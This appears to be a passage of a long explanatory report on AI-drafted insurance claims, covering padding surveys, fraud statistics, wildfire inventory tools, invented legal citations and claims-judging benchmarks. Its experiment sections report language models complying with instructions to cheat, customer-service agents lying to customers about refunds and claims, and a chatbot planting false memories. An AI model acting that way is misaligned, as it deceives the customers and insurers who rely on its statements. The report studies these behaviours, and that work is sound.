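*Households per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²*

Payments vary widely. With a standard deviation of $15,000, a trial would need 3,600 households per group to detect a $1,000 difference. Padding probably varies less. If its standard deviation were $3,000, 576 households per group would be enough to detect a $500 difference. Measuring padding requires checking each loss, which is expensive but could make the trial much smaller.

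It would be better for a university to hold the inspection records than an insurer. Florida requires insurers to report suspected fraud, as OPPAGA notes, and few people would volunteer for a study if an honest answer could get them prosecuted.

This trial would still measure only how claimants behave when insurers don't change their practices. In the economic models, easier padding leads insurers to discount everyone's claims, including those of people who never use AI. Measuring this effect would require offering the assistant to everyone in some randomly chosen counties, then checking whether honest claimants there receive less than honest claimants elsewhere. Insurers would also have to set their claims practices county by county, or the effect would spread to the comparison counties.

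## Surveys and experiments on exaggeration

Nobody seems to have run a trial on exaggeration in insurance claims drafted with AI. Researchers have instead asked people whether they pad claims, counted the exaggerated claims that insurers catch, and watched volunteers cheat for small sums.

### What people admit to

*The White Lie Effect*, a press release from the British insurer Admiral, reports a national survey in which 13% of people admitted to inflating an insurance claim and 25% said they had been tempted to. The release doesn't give the exact question or the number of respondents. The wording matters because people disagree about what counts as inflating. A homeowner who submitted the higher of two genuine quotes might say yes, while one who listed a vinyl sofa as leather might say no because he thinks the insurer owed him something for his trouble.

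The 13% is also a share of people, not of claims. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 people have ever made a claim, that each of them has made three, and that 130 of them have padded exactly one claim. Then 13% of people and 22% of claimants have padded a claim, but only 7% of claims contain padding. Some respondents will also have lied, presumably by denying that they padded.

Admiral found that 27% of people didn't know what counts as insurance fraud and thought that acts such as exaggerating a claim were legal. Not knowing the law wouldn't help them much in court if they knew what they wrote was false, but an assistant could easily correct the misunderstanding before they send the claim. The assistant might need to do more than mention prosecution, since only 19% said fear of legal consequences would most discourage them from exaggerating.

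American surveys have often measured whether people find padding acceptable, which is different from whether they do it. In a survey published in 2013 by the Insurance Research Council, which insurers fund, 24% of Americans found it acceptable to raise a claim by a small amount to make up for the deductible, down from about a third in 2002. In the 2013 results, 18% accepted padding to make up for premiums paid in years without a claim.

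"A small amount" can be a large share of a claim. In the invented kitchen claim, the homeowner would have to add about 15% to her $6,520 loss to recover the $1,000 deductible. She had agreed to bear the first $1,000 of any loss, probably in return for a lower premium, though she might feel that she was only getting her own money back.

The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an alliance of insurers, consumer groups and government agencies, has studied the reasons behind these attitudes. Its *Four Faces* studies, from 1997 and 2007, sorted Americans into moralists, realists, conformists and critics. Moralists had the least tolerance for fraud. Conformists were fairly tolerant because they thought many other people did it, and critics were the most tolerant and tended to blame insurers. Conformists and critics resemble people in the trust model, where lying feels less wrong when other customers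 cheat or insurers refuse valid claims. However, a survey can't establish whether the attitude or the padding came first, because someone who has padded a claim has a reason to decide afterward that the insurer deserved it.

Surveys about AI have so far produced more evidence about people's worries than about their conduct. In Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud*, 69% of consumers expected fraudulent claims to raise everyone's premiums over time, and 36% chose as a main concern that insurers would delay or deny legitimate claims after mistakenly flagging a document as altered. Verisk sells software for detecting altered images, so it gains if insurers take the problem seriously. Still, the concern about mistaken flags is reasonable for honest policyholders, particularly if they use AI to sharpen a blurry photograph.

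### Deductibles and reported losses

If people pad claims to recover the deductible, those with larger deductibles should report larger losses. Dionne and Gagné (2001) tested this on motor claims from Quebec in *Deductible Contracts Against Fraudulent Claims*.

Comparing average claims under different deductibles isn't enough to show exaggeration, because a higher deductible also removes small claims. Suppose three drivers have losses of $400, $800 and $1,500. With a $250 deductible, all three can claim, and the average reported loss is $900. With a $500 deductible, the first driver has nothing to gain by claiming, so the average rises to $1,150 even though nobody has lied.

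Dionne and Gagné allowed for the small losses that drivers don't report and still found that reported losses were higher when the deductible was higher, at least in accidents that involved no other vehicle. They took this as a sign of exaggeration, since a driver who hits a post is less likely to have a witness who can contradict him.

This is better evidence than a survey, because it comes from what people did when money was at stake. But drivers choose their deductibles, and those who choose high ones may differ in ways the insurer's records don't capture. It is also easier to keep quiet about hitting a post than about hitting another car, so if the correction for unreported losses was too small, the error would show up in the same group of accidents.

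The result also fits poorly with the simple version of the falsification model. In that model, padding depends on how much another false dollar claimed would add to the payout, which a fixed deductible doesn't change. The result is closer to the excuse in the Insurance Research Council's survey, in which people pad a claim up to the amount they feel they are owed.

### What insurers count as detected fraud

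The Association of British Insurers (ABI) publishes an annual total of bogus claims for its members. LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’* reports a 2025 total of £1.34 billion across 93,900 cases. The value rose by 14% in a year while the number of cases fell by 2.7%, which raised the average to £14,300.

Those changes depend on revised figures for 2024. ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* originally gave £1.16 billion and 98,400 cases for that year. The new comparison uses £1.18 billion and about 96,500 cases, a count inferred from the 2.7% fall. Against the original figures, the value rose by almost 16% and the number of cases fell by nearly 5%.

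Padding accounts for only part of the total. Professional Security's *Fraud round-up* defines an "exaggerated loss" as a deliberate attempt to raise the cost of a claim above its true value, and "contrived" fraud as creating or staging the incident or the loss.

| Detected in 2025 | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated loss | 26,900 | 29% |
| Contrived incident or loss | About 5,600 | 6% |
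| Everything else | About 61,400 | 65% |

Exaggeration is the most common type, but it accounts for less than a third of the cases. The totals also cover every kind of general insurance. Property claims made up 17,700 of the cases, worth £201 million, and coverage of the figures doesn't include how many of those were exaggerated.

Insurers decide what goes into these totals, and they can count a claim as detected fraud without a court ruling on it. Aviva, for example, identified 18,400 "suspect claims" worth £233 million in 2025, according to LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*. Aviva (2026) notes that the figures come from its own analysis. The total was a record, but it was also the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025.

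Aviva said that motor fraud was shifting from staged collisions toward exaggerated claims for damage, repair costs, hire cars and injuries. In property claims, it said, professional "enablers" were playing a growing role by inflating repair costs, the value of belongings and the scope of work. If that is right, policyholders aren't the only people padding claims, and some may not know that their contractor has added to the bill.

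An increase in detected fraud can mean more fraud or better detection. The fraud Admiral detected rose by 71% in 2025, from £50.9 million to £86.8 million, and the company attributed the rise to both exaggeration by customers and improvements in its own detection methods. It didn't say how much each contributed.

Nobody can count the fraud that insurers miss. Verisk's *Unmasking Fraud* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that it may be similar in size to the amount they detect, but the estimate appears in an announcement for a new fraud-detection product. Undetected fraud could also differ in kind from detected fraud. Invented crashes often involve several people and a trail of false records, while a homeowner who lists a more expensive rug than she owned leaves little evidence. Padding could therefore make up a much larger share of all fraud than its 29% share of detected cases.

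### Zurich's "one in five"

TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reported that the insurer Zurich had found that 20% of fake claims involved AI, with organized crime rings using it to fabricate supporting evidence.

The total behind this claim is clear enough. Simms (2026), in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*, gives the results for the year to September 30, 2026:

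| Type of claim | Fraudulent claims | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty (mainly injury and liability) | 2,380 | £61.6m | £25,900 |
| Motor | 1,027 | £28.1m | £27,400 |
| Property | 951 | £19.6m | £20,600 |
| All, as reported | 4,359 | £109.3m | £25,100 |

One-fifth of 4,359 is about 870 claims, which would be an important finding if Zurich had inspected the evidence in each file and found AI-generated material in that many. But the published accounts contain two other numbers close to a fifth, and both describe the insurer's use of AI. TechRadar itself reports that advanced analytics and AI identified £17.9 million of the fraud, or 16% of the total. *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Zurich's detection in motor and casualty rose by around 20% after it adopted a data platform from Quantexa.

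Someone could have misread either number as "AI is behind one in five fake claims." TechRadar may have had a separate figure from Zurich, but its article doesn't explain how anyone counted the AI-generated evidence. Scott Clayton, who runs Zurich's claims fraud team, told the press that such evidence is one of several tactics criminals use, along with staged accidents, but he gave no figure. Until Zurich publishes a method, the one-in-five figure shouldn't be used to estimate how often claimants use AI to lie.

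Even a sound count would be weak evidence about padding by ordinary policyholders. Zurich describes a platform that identifies the people, addresses, businesses and solicitors connected with a claim, then shows the claims handler any other claims or warning flags linked to them. This is a good way to find a crime ring, but it is much less likely to catch a homeowner with no suspicious connections who asks a chatbot to improve the description of her sofa.

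### Handing a dishonest task to a machine

Experiments, unlike insurers' records, can measure whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. The main evidence is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

In the first task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and a higher report earned them more money. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it:

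- With explicit rules, participants specified what the machine should report for each roll, such as a 6 whenever the die showed a 3.
- With training examples, they chose a set of earlier reports, honest or dishonest, for the machine to learn from.
- With a goal, they set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to write rules, and only 12 to 16% when they used the dial. The training examples also led to more cheating than the rules did. A participant who writes "report a 6" has to spell out the lie, but one who turns a dial toward profit can leave the lie to the machine and avoid thinking about it.

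*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the effects appeared whether participants chose to use the machine or had to. This is evidence against the explanation that people who like to cheat also prefer to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues then looked at the other half of the problem, which is whether the helper obeys. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either a person or a language model carried them out. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The researchers also used a second task, in which people reported their earnings and paid tax on whatever they reported. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the models complied much more often than people did:

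| Task | People who complied | Models that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax report | 26% | 61% |

Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, 2025) that models told to cheat partially sometimes struggled with the nuance and behaved more dishonestly than people given the same instruction. A policyholder who asks an assistant to "round things up a bit" could therefore get more padding than she intended.

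Köbis and colleagues also tested different warnings meant to stop the models from complying. General appeals to ethics did little. The most effective warning named the task and forbade the specific lie, and it worked best in the user's own message. Even warnings like this usually reduced compliance without eliminating it.

In the experiments, warnings were less effective in the developer's hidden instructions than in the user's own prompt. This is a problem for insurance. "Don't add any item or detail I haven't given you" is a good instruction for an honest homeowner worried about mistakes, but someone who wants to pad a claim won't type it, so the developer would have to supply the warning.

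### "Maximize profit" and "maximize my payout"

Typing "get me the most you can for this claim" is a lot like turning the dial toward profit, because in both cases a person names the result she wants and leaves the method to a machine. If the draft describes a better sofa than the one she owned, she can tell herself that she never asked for the exaggeration.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks, though, because a die roll has only one true value. A participant could earn more from a roll of 3 only by reporting a different number, so choosing profit over accuracy meant asking for a lie. In the kitchen claim, the assistant raised the total by $4,820 without making a false statement. A request to maximize an insurance claim can be honest, so the experiment can't show how many people who make such requests want to cheat.

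The dial also presented accuracy and profit as opposites. A homeowner using a chat window isn't shown that choice, and she may never consider that seeking a larger payout could make her claim less honest. She might ask for more without any dishonest intention, or she might fail to notice when the assistant makes the claim dishonest.

The die task also differs from an insurance claim in what happens after the request. Participants didn't have to check the machine's reports or swear to them. A policyholder may have to do both, and she risks prosecution and the loss of a valid claim, while participants risked nothing. On the other hand, she could gain thousands of dollars from a lie, while participants could gain only small amounts. She may also feel that her insurer has treated her badly, a motive that had no equivalent in the die task.

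The experiment's most useful lesson for insurance claims probably concerns how an assistant collects information. An assistant that asks "What was the sofa made of?" makes a dishonest user type the lie herself, much like the participants who had to write rules. She doesn't have to if the assistant accepts "maximize my payout" and fills in the details. There seems to be no published experiment comparing these two designs using insurance claims, though one would be cheap to run.

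### Newer models, working for the company

Köbis and colleagues tested models that are now old. The closest thing to a follow-up, though not a replication, is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, an August 2026 preprint that tested 18 newer and older models as customer-service agents. The agents represented the company and could lie to customers about refunds, deposits, health-insurance claims and four other matters.

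Each test begins with a neutral question about whether a customer is entitled to what he wants, given the written policy and his records. The test continues only if the customer is owed something and the model answers correctly, so a later denial can't be explained by ignorance. The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three conditions: it has no reason to deny the claim, a private business goal that favors denial, or an explicit order to deny the claim and give a false explanation. Another language model reads the conversation and marks any false statements, supporting each finding with an exact quotation.

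Here are some of the results for customers who started out suspicious of the agent:

| Model | Lied with a business goal only | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 32% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

Each figure is based on at most 64 cases, so the 2% represents one lie. Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 24% with a business goal and 69% under orders.

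Llama 3.3 lied readily in both studies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, even when their instructions included worked examples of deception. The high compliance rates from 2025 therefore don't describe every newer model, and the choice of assistant could matter a great deal. But newer models aren't all honest, as DeepSeek V4 Pro, also from 2026, shows. A model that refuses to cheat a customer in the conversation might also still help a customer cheat an insurer.

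An insurer could deploy one of the less honest models with instructions to keep costs down, and the model could deny valid claims even though nobody had told it to lie. Except in debt collection, 82 to 96% of the lies involved a false statement about policy, such as a made-up rule that opened packages can't be refunded. Customers can check such statements against the written policy. When the 11 models that lied most did so for a business goal, suspicious simulated customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting ones caught 32%. The suspicious customers were designed to be more likely to check, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real people. But a policyholder could check in much the same way by asking her own assistant to find the clause that the insurer's chatbot is relying on.

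The experiment can also be applied in reverse, to a claims app that earns a percentage of the payout. Its developer could give it a private goal of larger claims, and some models might then exaggerate without being told to. This is only an analogy, because the agents in the study were protecting a company's money, while the app would be seeking money for its user. When the researchers trained models by rewarding results that favored the company, lying didn't significantly increase, and training for honesty reduced it. But they trained only a few small models on modest amounts of data, so training a large model on thousands of real settlements could produce a different result.

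To test a policyholder's assistant properly, researchers would also need to check first that the model knew the sofa was vinyl, then ask it to maximize the claim and see what it wrote. No published test seems to have done this.

### False memories

An assistant can also put false items into a claim when neither it nor the user intends to lie. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. They showed 200 people a short silent video of a robbery, then questioned most of them about it using a written survey, a scripted chatbot, or a chatbot built on a language model. A control group skipped this step.

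Five of the questions were misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers had dropped off their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. The language-model chatbot also agreed with people's answers and elaborated on them, as the researchers had instructed. It produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. Its misleading questions succeeded 36% of the time. A week later, people who had used the chatbot still had the false memories and were more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

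This is an early result from one fairly small study, and its chatbot was designed to mislead. An ordinary assistant wouldn't set out to mislead, but it could easily ask a question that assumes something false and then agree warmly with the answer. People know their own kitchens far better than a video they have watched once, so they should be harder to mislead about them. But a claimant may have lost the kitchen in a fire, may be making the list weeks later, and has a financial reason to believe they owned a stand mixer.

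Pataranutaporn and colleagues later tested pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025). They showed 200 people images, then AI-edited versions of the same images or videos made from them. AI-generated videos of edited images had the strongest effect, leading to about twice as many false recollections as the unedited images. An assistant that generated a picture of a lost living room to jog the owner's memory could have a similar effect, even if the owner understood that the picture was only a reconstruction.

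### Prompting for commonly forgotten items

Most people find it easier to recognize an item than to recall it, so a list of commonly forgotten belongings should help owners remember many things they really had. But the same list also goes to people who never had those things and could claim them anyway.

Take everyone whose inventory lacks a certain item. Let *p* be the share who did own it, *r* the chance that a reminder brings it back to an owner, and *f* the chance that the reminder persuades someone who never had one:

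*True additions = p × r*

*False additions = (1 − p) × f*

Suppose that *r* is 60% and *f* is 5%. These numbers are invented, as are the values of *p* in the table, which gives the result of reminding 1,000 people:

| Item missing from the list | Share who owned it | True additions | False additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corkscrew | 80% | 480 | 10 |
| Stand mixer | 20% | 120 | 40 |
| Fur coat | 2% | 12 | 49 |

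Reminding claimants about corkscrews is very useful and reminding them about fur coats is harmful, even though people are equally suggestible about both, because nearly every household has a corkscrew and few have a fur coat. An assistant should therefore remind claimants freely about common items and sparingly about rare, expensive ones. But expensive items add the most to a claim, so an assistant tuned to produce large payouts would learn to do the opposite.

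An honest false memory isn't padding, but it still adds money to the claim that the insurer doesn't owe. A list of commonly forgotten items can also encourage deliberate padding, because a dishonest claimant can use it to pick additions that will look normal.

The assistant can reduce the risk by asking for memories before it suggests any. Police interviewers use a method called the cognitive interview, in which a witness mentally returns to the scene and describes everything she can before the interviewer asks about details. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) combined 25 years of studies in *The Cognitive Interview* and found that the method produced many more correct details, with a small increase in errors. For a claim, the assistant could ask the owner to picture standing at the kitchen door and describe the room from left to right. It could then ask what she kept in the corner cabinet,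 and mention particular items only at the end.

It should also avoid rewarding her answer with something like "Great, that will add $400," which gives her a reason to remember the mixer. Asking "Do you remember where you bought it?" gives her a chance to realize that she is thinking of her sister's. If she saves her unaided list and marks the items she added after a reminder, she can tell the insurer which are which, and she won't have to rely on memory alone if it asks about the mixer a year later.

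## Reports of claims and complaints drafted with AI

After the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County, thousands of families had to write inventories of belongings the fires had destroyed. Some used ChatGPT or tools that other survivors had built. Their accounts make up much of the public record on AI-drafted property claims, along with complaints from the ombudsmen and insurers who have to read AI-drafted documents.

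### Lists of lost belongings

By July 2025, the Eaton Fire Survivors Network was supporting more than 2,500 displaced residents, according to Blake and Roland (2025) in *AI tools are helping survivors of deadly California wildfires with insurance problems*. One member, Andrew King, a former high school principal, was running workshops in libraries and at kitchen tables to teach older survivors and others how to use AI for their claims.

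King had lost his own house, and his inventory had more than 2,000 rows. He described using AI as "a conversation almost with yourself about what you've lost". That also describes the risk well, because King was relying on his memory of the house and no one else in the conversation had ever seen it. Blake and Roland don't report how many of the rows King could support with photographs or receipts, how he priced them, or what his insurer paid.

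In August the network held a webinar where King gave away ChatGPT prompts for understanding a policy, writing letters and building an inventory. Chen told members in the network's newsletter, *EFSN Community Update*, that the tools could "potentially unlock tens or even hundreds of thousands more". A family that would otherwise stop at California's 60% payment could gain that much, but the newsletter gives no example of a claim that rose. Families whose insurers had already paid for contents without a list would gain less, and the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara reports more insurance companies paying wildfire survivors* (2025) says a growing number of insurers were doing this.

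Palmer (2025) reports in *Free AI inventory tool serves as solution for California wildfire victims* that Bevelmade, a free website, lists what it recognizes in each room from users' pictures or videos and estimates a value. Adam Freed and two friends built it after fire destroyed his parents' home of almost 50 years. His parents had tried writing lists by hand, and his mother said the work exhausted them even with photographs to look at. In *Contents (Personal Property) Insurance Claim Help Workshop*, United Policyholders advertised a three-hour session planned around the website.

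A photograph is good evidence that an object was in the room when someone took the picture. It is weaker evidence of the object's brand or quality, and it can't show whether the owner later gave the object away. The values are the software's estimates. Palmer adds that the tool can find forgotten items, even ones in a drawer. But no photograph shows the inside of a closed drawer, so those items must come from the owner's memory or from a suggestion.

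For people with no photographs, the software focuses on commonly forgotten items such as microwaves and food processors, according to Circling the News' *There’s Help for Dealing with Insurance*. A reminder about microwaves is less likely to lead people to claim something they didn't own, because more kitchens have a microwave than a food processor.

Sarah Schlichter, a writer at the personal finance site NerdWallet, tested the app Bevelmade on her office for *We Tested Home Inventory Apps. These Are the Best Ones*. From one photograph, it listed more than 20 objects, including a desk chair at $250 and a waste basket at $40. It also priced her cheap keyboard at $150 and mistook her router for a diffuser. She found the entries easy to correct, but she still had the keyboard to check, whereas someone whose office had burned down might accept the $150 without thinking about it.

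When she entered a queen-size bed, the site suggested adding a mattress, a bed frame and a night table. This helps an owner who forgot the night table. But if her price for the bed already included the mattress and frame, accepting the suggestions would count those two items twice.

Pricing errors in a long inventory matter most when they run in the same direction. Suppose that each price in a 2,000-row list is typically off by $50, as often too low as too high, and that the errors are independent:

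*Typical error in the total = $50 × √2,000 ≈ $2,200*

If the software instead set every price $10 too high, each row would look more accurate, but the total would be $20,000 too high. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Bevelmade's prices are too high or too low on average.

InventAI, another app Schlichter tested, recognizes objects but leaves the prices to the user. *Free Claims Inventory Tool*, from the insurance agency Bill Layne Insurance, suggests descriptions and values but warns that they may be wrong. Checking 2,000 rows at a minute each would take more than 33 hours, so a tired owner should start with the expensive items.

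Reminding people of things they might have owned predates AI drafting tools. United Policyholders offers a spreadsheet with hundreds of suggested items, including a cassette player. Everyone gets the same list, so the suggestions don't adapt to favor those that lead to larger claims.

### Estimates for rebuilding a house

Dennis Salguero's elderly parents lost their home in a California wildfire, and he thought their insurer's rebuilding estimate was far too low. He used the free versions of several AI models to draft an appeal and included their estimates of the rebuilding cost, according to CBS News' *Family taps AI to fight insurance company after California wildfires destroy home*. The loss of the house is not in doubt, but the summary of the report doesn't include any figures, an independent check of the models' estimates or a response from the insurer.

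CBS News describes the insurer's estimate as well below "market value". If that means what the house would have sold for, it is the wrong comparison, because a sale price includes the land and the policy pays to rebuild. If it means what local builders charge, Salguero may have had a strong case. Asking several models is a sensible way to catch a wild figure from one of them, but their agreement is weak evidence of the right price, since they may all have been trained on the same out-of-date construction costs. A bid from a builder who had seen the plans would be better evidence.

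ClaimArchitect, a startup in Pacific Palisades, sells homeowners a rebuilding estimate that resembles a contractor's bid. The homeowner uploads the policy and the adjuster's estimate. The company then prices the rebuild using AI tools, construction-estimating software, old photographs and any available plans, and has a general contractor check the result. A sample report ran to 38 pages and more than 400 lines, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Tool Identifies Insurance Payout Estimate Gaps*.

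The company said that in all 37 cases it had analyzed, the insurer's offer was below its own estimate of the rebuilding cost. The average gap was $1.5 million and the median $1.4 million, with a range from $164,000 to $3.4 million.

These figures come from a vendor and cover its own customers, who probably came to it because their offers looked low. The article calls the company's number the "actual cost to rebuild", but it was an estimate. The contractor's review is a useful check, though the company arranged it. A better test would compare the estimates with what the clients eventually paid their builders, but no such comparison seems to be public.

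ClaimArchitect charges a flat $5,000 and refunds it if its estimate is no higher than the adjuster's, so the company earns nothing extra for exceeding the adjuster's estimate by a larger amount. The refund probably doesn't explain these results, because a company that raised its estimates just enough to keep the fee would have reported some that were only slightly higher than the adjuster's. Either the offers were far too low for rebuilding or the company's method produces high estimates.

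Even if accurate, the gap between the rebuilding cost and the insurer's offer wouldn't measure underpayment. Suppose a house costs $2.6 million to rebuild, the insurance limit is $1.2 million and the insurer offers $1.1 million. The gap is $1.5 million, but the homeowner could recover at most another $100,000. Carolyn Kousky, who runs the nonprofit Insurance for Good, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that the shortfalls could come from outdated policies, exclusions, sublimits or a decision to buy less coverage. A homeowner whose limit is high enough could still compare the report's 400 lines with the adjuster's and ask about any that are missing.

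### Long complaints and invented law

New Zealand's Insurance & Financial Services Ombudsman Scheme, which settles disputes between customers and insurers, has received complaints 300 pages long. In April 2026, it warned people to check what AI tools tell them (Lucas, 2026, *IFSO warns consumers to verify AI-generated complaint advice*). The ombudsman, Karen Stevens, said a clear account of what had gone wrong was much more useful than pages of legislation and case law.

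Some of the case law was also fictional. In other complaints, the AI had missed an exclusion or relied on overseas information that didn't apply in New Zealand. One Google AI summary suggested that "up to 80-90% of cases can result in success if people persist", which Stevens called misleading.

In *AI-written complaints too long and often wrong, ombudsman says*, the scheme gave two possible reasons for its rise in complaints. AI may be making it easier to complain, or leading people to believe they will win. The first would help people whose insurers had underpaid them, while the second would mostly waste everyone's time. The scheme could show which matters more by publishing how often AI-assisted complaints succeed compared with others.

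The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service reported similar problems a few weeks earlier. Harris (2026), its chief operating officer, wrote in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that in a small sample of cases, up to a third of the responses to the service's initial assessments seemed to be written by AI or with a lot of its help. The worst examples came from paid representatives, including claims management companies and lawyers, some of whom had sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision.

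The "third" is weak evidence about insurance claims, because the service also handles complaints about banks and other financial firms, and the sample covered people replying to an initial assessment, who may be more argumentative than those who never reply. Harris doesn't explain how staff recognized the AI text. He also says the problem is not yet major for the industry, and that AI can help people with limited English, low literacy or neurodevelopmental conditions explain what happened to them.

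*Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, from the British consumer group Which?, advises people to research their rights, then write a detailed prompt. Its example asks a chatbot to write a complaint saying that the user's bank has broken a particular rule on refunds. This works if the user is right about the rule, but otherwise she has asked the chatbot to argue for her mistake. It would be safer to ask the chatbot first whether the rule applies, and for the strongest reason it might not.

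Invented law and excessive length are different from a false fact about the loss. A homeowner who cites a case that doesn't exist hasn't changed the loss she is claiming for, and the insurer or ombudsman can look the case up. But if she writes that her ruined laminate cabinets were oak, the claim is inflated, and she may be the only person who can tell. The ombudsmen warn mainly about invented law and excessive length, and they don't report how many complaints overstated a loss.

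A long submission can make false facts harder to find, though. A claims handler who spends an afternoon looking up cited cases that don't exist has less time to notice that the claim lists a second dishwasher that the claimant never owned.

Legal errors can also cost an honest claimant money she is owed. If an assistant told a Californian that she had two years to sue, as the HO-3 allows, when her own policy allowed only 12 months, she could lose the right to sue over a valid claim.

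### The sanctions in *Lacey v. State Farm*

Courts punish invented citations more severely than ombudsmen do. In *Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Co.*, a brief filed for a former Los Angeles County district attorney cited cases that didn't exist and misquoted legal authorities, according to Bailey. A court-appointed special master found that about a third of the citations were flawed and that the plaintiff's side hadn't properly reviewed the AI-assisted draft. The court struck the filings and imposed more than $31,000 in sanctions.

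The errors were in the legal citations, not in any description of the loss, so correcting them would not have changed the amount in dispute. The court described the failure to check citations as reckless, but that failure is different from not caring whether a claim is true.

Bailey also mentions a Georgia man who represented himself in a homeowners' dispute with State Farm and had his case dismissed. Joseph Raetzer, a lawyer, said that filings of this kind look clean until someone reads the substance. A policyholder who is only writing to her insurer is unlikely to face sanctions for a bad citation, but she can avoid bad citations by quoting the policy and leaving out any case she hasn't read.

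### False facts that insurers catch or miss

LBC reports that Aviva is seeing more claims supported by AI-generated images and altered documents, especially in motor insurance, where people use them to fabricate accident scenes and damage. Aviva doesn't say how many. Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* reports that the home insurance fraud Aviva detected rose by 15% in 2025, and that it was often hidden in otherwise genuine claims that customers had padded by inflating the damage, the repairs or the value of their belongings. Aviva doesn't attribute the rise to AI.

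The opinion column *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026) makes a stronger accusation in its title. The title is literally true only if someone who would have filed an honest claim files a dishonest one because of the chatbot, rather than just overlooking a wrong word in its draft. The cases insurers detect can't show how often either happens, because nobody knows what the same people would have written without the chatbot.

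Undetected padding is even harder to measure. An insurer that catches 50 padded claims written with AI would publish the same total whether it had caught half of all such claims and missed 50, or caught one in 20 and missed 950.

The survivors' stories have the opposite bias, since a network that teaches people to use AI has an incentive to mention members whose claims went well. A homeowner who used a chatbot to write an accurate list and received what she was owed may never appear in anyone's account. Davis says in *When Claimants Use AI* that policyholders' use of AI to submit claims and contest decisions is adding to insurers' costs and workload, which is plausible whether or not the claims are honest. J.D. Power's 13% measures only use, not what people wrote or received. So no one can work out from these reports how common recovery, error and padding are.

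### How well models judge a claim

The accuracy of the advice is easier to measure. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, contains 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health insurance claims based on real claim materials and insurance rules. Six models read each claim, decided whether the insurer should pay and, if so, calculated how much. An amount counted as correct only if it was almost exact.

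| Model | Right on whether to pay, all claims | Same, property claims | Right on decision and amount | Average error in amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% | 80% | 70% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 78% | 64% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 84% | 73% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 75% | 69% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 77% | 74% | 65% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74% | 72% | 48% | 29% |

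The last column covers payable claims that the model recognized as payable. On the $5,520 kitchen claim, a 6% error would be about $330 and a 29% error about $1,600.

Four claims experts who judged a sample of the cases got 97% of the decisions and 96% of the amounts right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts could see the individual rules, while the models had the claim file but not the text of those rules when they decided whether to pay. A homeowner who uploads her whole policy might therefore get better answers than the table suggests, but her file will probably have gaps and contradictions that the synthetic files lack. The scores also may not carry over to an HO-3 homeowners policy, since the benchmark's one published example is a medical policy priced in yuan.

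GPT-5.6 Sol had also written the cases, which could have given it an advantage. The researchers repeated the test with cases written by a DeepSeek model, and no model's accuracy on any type of insurance changed by more than about one percentage point.

All six models were least accurate, at 70 to 76%, when judging what had happened and whether it caused the loss. Those questions decided whether the kitchen claim was worth $5,520 or possibly nothing. The researchers also changed selected facts in each file and submitted the new version separately. When a change should have reversed a model's correct judgment about eligibility, cause or coverage, the model got the new version wrong in 29 to 40% of cases. A homeowner who mentions the damp patch in March could therefore still get an answer that assumes a sudden burst.

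A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95% of the individual rules correctly, but it got every rule right in only 37% of cases. This is roughly what one would expect if its errors were independent, since a case has about 23 rules on average:

*Chance of getting all 23 right = 0.955²³ ≈ 35%*

By the same arithmetic, a letter that relies on two rules has about a 91% chance of stating both correctly. Each extra legal point adds another chance of error, which is another argument against the 300-page complaint.

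*InsClaimBench* doesn't report whether the models more often approved claims they should have refused or refused claims they should have approved. The second mistake can do a policyholder much more harm. If an assistant wrongly tells her that the burst pipe is covered, she files an accurate claim and the insurer refuses it, so she loses some time and the claim might count against her at renewal. If it wrongly tells her that the pipe isn't covered, she may never file and could lose the whole $5,520. Neither mistake inflates the claim as long as she describes the leak truthfully. For a loss that large, she shouldn't give up just because an assistant tells her the damage isn't covered. She can ask it which clause excludes the damage, read that clause in her own policy, and ask the insurer about it in writing.
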